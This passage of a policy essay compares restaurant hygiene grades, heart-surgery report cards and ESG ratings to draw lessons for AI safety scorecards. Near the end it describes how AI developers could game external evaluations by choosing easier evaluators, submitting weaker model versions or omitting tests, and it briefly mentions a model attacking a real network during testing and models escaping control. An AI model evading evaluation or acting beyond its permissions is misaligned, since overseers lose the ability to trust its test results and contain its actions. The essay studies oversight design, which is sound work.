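| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles introduces grades) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other Southern California counties, they found an "effect" about as large as the one in Los Angeles, although none of those counties had changed how it graded restaurants.

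They also found a flaw in Jin and Leslie's original formula. It used other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, as a second comparison because restaurant grades should not affect them. But it assumed that food poisoning and these other disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when food poisoning was falling there and the other disorders were rising.

Hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 17% in both Los Angeles and the rest of Southern California, while admissions for other digestive disorders rose by 8% or 9% in both. The corrected calculation therefore shows no drop due to the grades, whereas the original formula, applied to the same places, gives a drop of about 24%.

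Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and customers, and those findings may well be right. But a higher score does not necessarily mean safer food. Ho had earlier found that New York's inspectors scored so differently from one another that their grades were unreliable.

### Report cards for heart surgeons

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Both states also named individual surgeons. They used medical records to adjust the rates for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons who took difficult cases would not look worse than they were.

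However, a surgeon can see things that are not in the records. Suppose 100 patients look equally ill in their records, but the surgeon can tell that 20 of them are frailer. If 1% of the sturdier patients and 10% of the frail ones die, the expected death rate is 2.8%. A surgeon who turns away ten frail patients and replaces them with sturdier ones cuts the rate to 1.9% without operating any better.

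*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) looked for this behaviour in records of elderly American patients from 1987 to 1994, comparing trends in the two states with trends elsewhere. It also looked at everyone who had gone to hospital with a heart attack, a group that did not depend on whom surgeons chose to operate on.

After the report cards came out, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania were 2.4% to 5.3% less ill than the trend elsewhere would predict, as measured by their hospital care in the previous year. Surgeons did more bypasses on healthier patients, who gained no measurable benefit. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, the share who returned with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%.

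The report cards helped some people, because more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals. But Dranove and colleagues concluded that the cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. If they had studied only the patients who got surgery, they would have seen the death rate fall by about one percentage point and could have called the policy a success.

*The Role of Information in Medical Markets* (Cutler, Huckman and Landrum, 2004) compared hospitals within New York from 1991 to 1999 and found a more favourable result. In the year after the state first flagged a hospital for high mortality, the hospital lost about five of its roughly 50 bypass patients a month. Its adjusted death rate fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 3.8% before the flag, and stayed lower for three years. Hospitals flagged for low mortality did not gain a significant number of patients.

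The flagged hospitals lost only healthier patients and treated as many severe cases as before, the opposite of what we'd expect if they were turning sick people away. But Cutler and colleagues measured deaths only among patients who had surgery, and comparing hospitals within New York can't reveal a change that affected all of them. Some flagged hospitals may also have had an unlucky year and would have improved anyway. Both studies could be right if the worst hospitals improved while surgeons in general became more cautious.

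New York's falling death rate is not strong evidence by itself that public ratings work. The review *Cardiac surgery report cards* points to a decline across the country, including in states that did not monitor quality. It also describes a confidential alternative in northern New England, where surgical teams visited one another and identified the best practices. The review calls this approach highly effective, though it gives patients no information for choosing a hospital.

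Why surgeons responded is less clear. MDedge reported that Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein of Harvard found no sign that New York's reports shifted market share to better hospitals, though surgeons with low grades were more likely to retire or stop practising. In *Information and Quality when Motivation is Intrinsic*, Kolstad (2013) separated Pennsylvania surgeons' desire to keep patients from their desire to do the job well. When the report cards gave surgeons new information about their own performance, the desire to do the job well produced a response four times as large as the desire to keep patients.

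### Ratings of big companies for investors

KLD Research & Analytics began rating large American companies around 1990, for investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible firms. Its ratings resemble AI scorecards more than restaurant grades do, because they covered many kinds of conduct and relied heavily on public information.

In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) argued that poorly rated firms have the most reason to respond, particularly if they can improve cheaply or expect to gain a lot from improving, and tested this on environmental ratings. Sharkey and Bromley later chose KLD's environmental ratings for their study partly because earlier research had linked being rated to cutting pollution.

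Sharkey and Bromley found that unrated manufacturers cut their toxic emissions as KLD rated more of their peers, but only in highly regulated industries. Managers may have expected KLD to rate their companies next.

Favorable ratings had a different effect. KLD rated a company as generous if it gave at least 1.5% of its pre-tax profits to charity, hoping that the others would give more. Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos report in *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) that the companies rated generous cut their giving by about a quarter, from just over 2% of profits to about 1.5%. The other companies did not respond.

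Lewis and Carlos think managers feared shareholders would see a reputation for generosity as a sign of waste. Analysts and large investors did eventually mark down companies with favourable ratings. Giving probably didn't fall just because it was drifting back to the average, since the generous companies had been giving more for many years before KLD rated them.

KLD's ratings were also better at recording bad conduct than good. They listed each company's environmental "concerns", such as past violations, and "strengths", such as good practices. *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, by Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, found that companies with more concerns went on to pollute slightly more and break more rules. The strengths did not accurately predict pollution or violations.

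### The conditions under which ratings worked

| Rating | Who could act on it | Cost of a bad rating | Source of the rater's information | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant hygiene | Diners | Less revenue than restaurants with an A | Visits by government inspectors | Inspection scores rose; no credible evidence of less food poisoning |
| Heart surgery | Patients, referring doctors, surgeons | Flagged hospitals lost about 10% of bypass patients for a year | Medical records that hospitals had to submit | Deaths fell at flagged New York hospitals; sicker patients did worse across the two states |
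| KLD on the environment | Investors | Less appeal to investors who care about pollution | Mainly public information | Companies cut emissions, including some unrated ones in regulated industries |
| KLD on charity | Investors | Little, since investors marked down the companies KLD praised | Mainly public information | Generous companies gave less |

In the more successful cases, somebody could act on the rating, such as a diner who walked past a restaurant with a C grade or a surgeon who cared about a poor record. The result was also hard to fake, because an inspector visited or the hospital had to report each death. A government usually either collected the information or regulated the industry.

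None of these conditions was enough by itself. Los Angeles had all of them, and there is still no good evidence that its restaurant grades prevented illness. Surgeons could hardly conceal a death, but they could protect their ratings by turning away high-risk patients.

### Who would act on an AI grade

A diner who ignores a restaurant's C grade may get food poisoning that night, but a company that buys access to a poorly graded AI model is unlikely to be harmed itself if someone else uses the model to make a weapon.

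In an article from Stanford GSB (2005), Leslie doubted that a report card for health insurers would work as well as restaurant grades. Some customers want the cheapest care and others want the best, so the same grade would not mean the same thing to everyone. He also warned that insurers might try to raise their grades even if the criteria were the wrong ones. Both problems apply to the AI Safety Index, whose overall letter grade covers topics from whistleblowing to superintelligence.

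eWeek's advice that corporate buyers ask for independent test results is not evidence that any of them changed supplier. Better evidence would be a contract that required a minimum grade, or sales figures that moved after a new edition. Even then, a researcher would have to separate the grade from the release of a better or cheaper model.

Insurers that would have to pay for damage a model caused have a more direct interest than most customers. They could charge a company less if outsiders had tested its model thoroughly. But the evidence from heart surgery on whether insurers use public ratings is mixed. Dranove and colleagues write that many private insurers used death rates when deciding which hospitals to include in their networks, whereas Cutler and colleagues cite research suggesting that managed-care insurers in New York did not. An AI insurer might also ignore public grades because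 it could ask to see the test reports before agreeing to cover the company.

Investors could push for more outside testing or less, since lawsuits and delayed launches both cost money. If they treat a good safety grade the way KLD's investors treated generosity, the best-graded company has a reason to do no more than its rivals. Google DeepMind's longest period of outside testing shrank to match OpenAI's, though nothing on record links that change to a grade.

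Staff and recruits may be the most promising audience for the grades, judging by Kolstad's result for surgeons. AI researchers choose between employers, and many care whether their work is dangerous. To test whether grades influence them, someone could ask researchers who turned down a job what they had known about each company's testing. A simpler test would be to show some applicants the grades and others only the companies' own safety pages, then compare which offers they accept.

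However, surgeons responded to information that was new to them. An AI company already knows how long it gave its testers but may not know what its rivals did, so a scorecard that simply compares how many days and how much access each company gave could affect its staff more than a letter grade would.

### What AI companies could do to look better

AI graders rely mostly on what companies choose to disclose, whereas the rater in Los Angeles sent inspectors. KLD's record suggests that company disclosures are weakest as evidence when they are favourable. A list of outside testers resembles what KLD counted as a strength, while a broken promise or a model that attacked a real network during a test resembles what it counted as a concern. Graders might predict future conduct better if they gave more weight to such failures, but companies would then have more reason to hide them.

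A good grade would be harder to fake if scorecards graded the results of external tests rather than whether the tests took place, but this could lead companies to behave like the surgeons. A company that expected an alarming result could choose an evaluator with easier tests, send a weaker version of the model, or leave out tests for the danger that worried it most. Any of these would improve its published results without making the model safer.

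Graders would also need an adjustment like the one hospital ratings make for how sick patients are. A more capable model will often do better on a test of hacking or virology, so its developer would look worse than the developer of a weak model that nobody had made safe. Adjusting for capability would be difficult because evaluators are partly trying to measure the ability to do dangerous things.

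One remedy is for someone other than the company to set the tests and choose the evaluators. New York could compare hospitals because state law required all of them to report every bypass patient on the same form. Rules requiring every AI company to give the same evaluators the same minimum access would allow similar comparisons.

The effect of ratings on companies that have no grade yet may also depend on regulation. If AI companies resemble the manufacturers that Sharkey and Bromley studied, Amazon and Microsoft might improve their testing because they expect the AI Safety Index to cover them next. But Sharkey and Bromley found this effect only in highly regulated industries, and current AI laws mostly require companies to assess and disclose risks. They don't limit how dangerous a model may be in the way that pollution laws limit what a factory may release.

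### Too few companies and too few disasters

Cutler and colleagues had about 3,400 monthly records from New York's hospitals, and KLD rated hundreds of companies. The AI Safety Index covers only nine, so a change of management at one of them can alter the industry average.

Hospitals also change slowly. New York released its 1999 figures in September 2002, and patients could still learn something about a hospital from them. An AI company may release several models in that time, with different abilities and different testers, so a three-year-old grade would be close to useless. A researcher comparing a company before and after a grade would often be comparing two different models as well.

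The hardest problem is that the worst harms from AI are rare or have never happened. Even food poisoning is sometimes too rare and irregular to show whether ratings work. Ho and colleagues had planned to use hospital admissions to judge a randomised trial of restaurant grades around Seattle, but found that admissions varied too much to detect even a 20% improvement reliably. In 2014, one salmonella outbreak linked to a poultry producer put about 186 Californians in hospital, possibly nearly a fifth of the state's usual yearly total for all food poisoning.

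Los Angeles alone had about 213 hospital admissions for salmonella in a typical year. There have been no engineered pandemics or models that escaped human control so far, and there would probably be none for years whether or not grades made companies safer. A study of AI scorecards therefore has to measure something earlier, such as how many dangerous flaws outside testers find before release and how many of them the company fixes.
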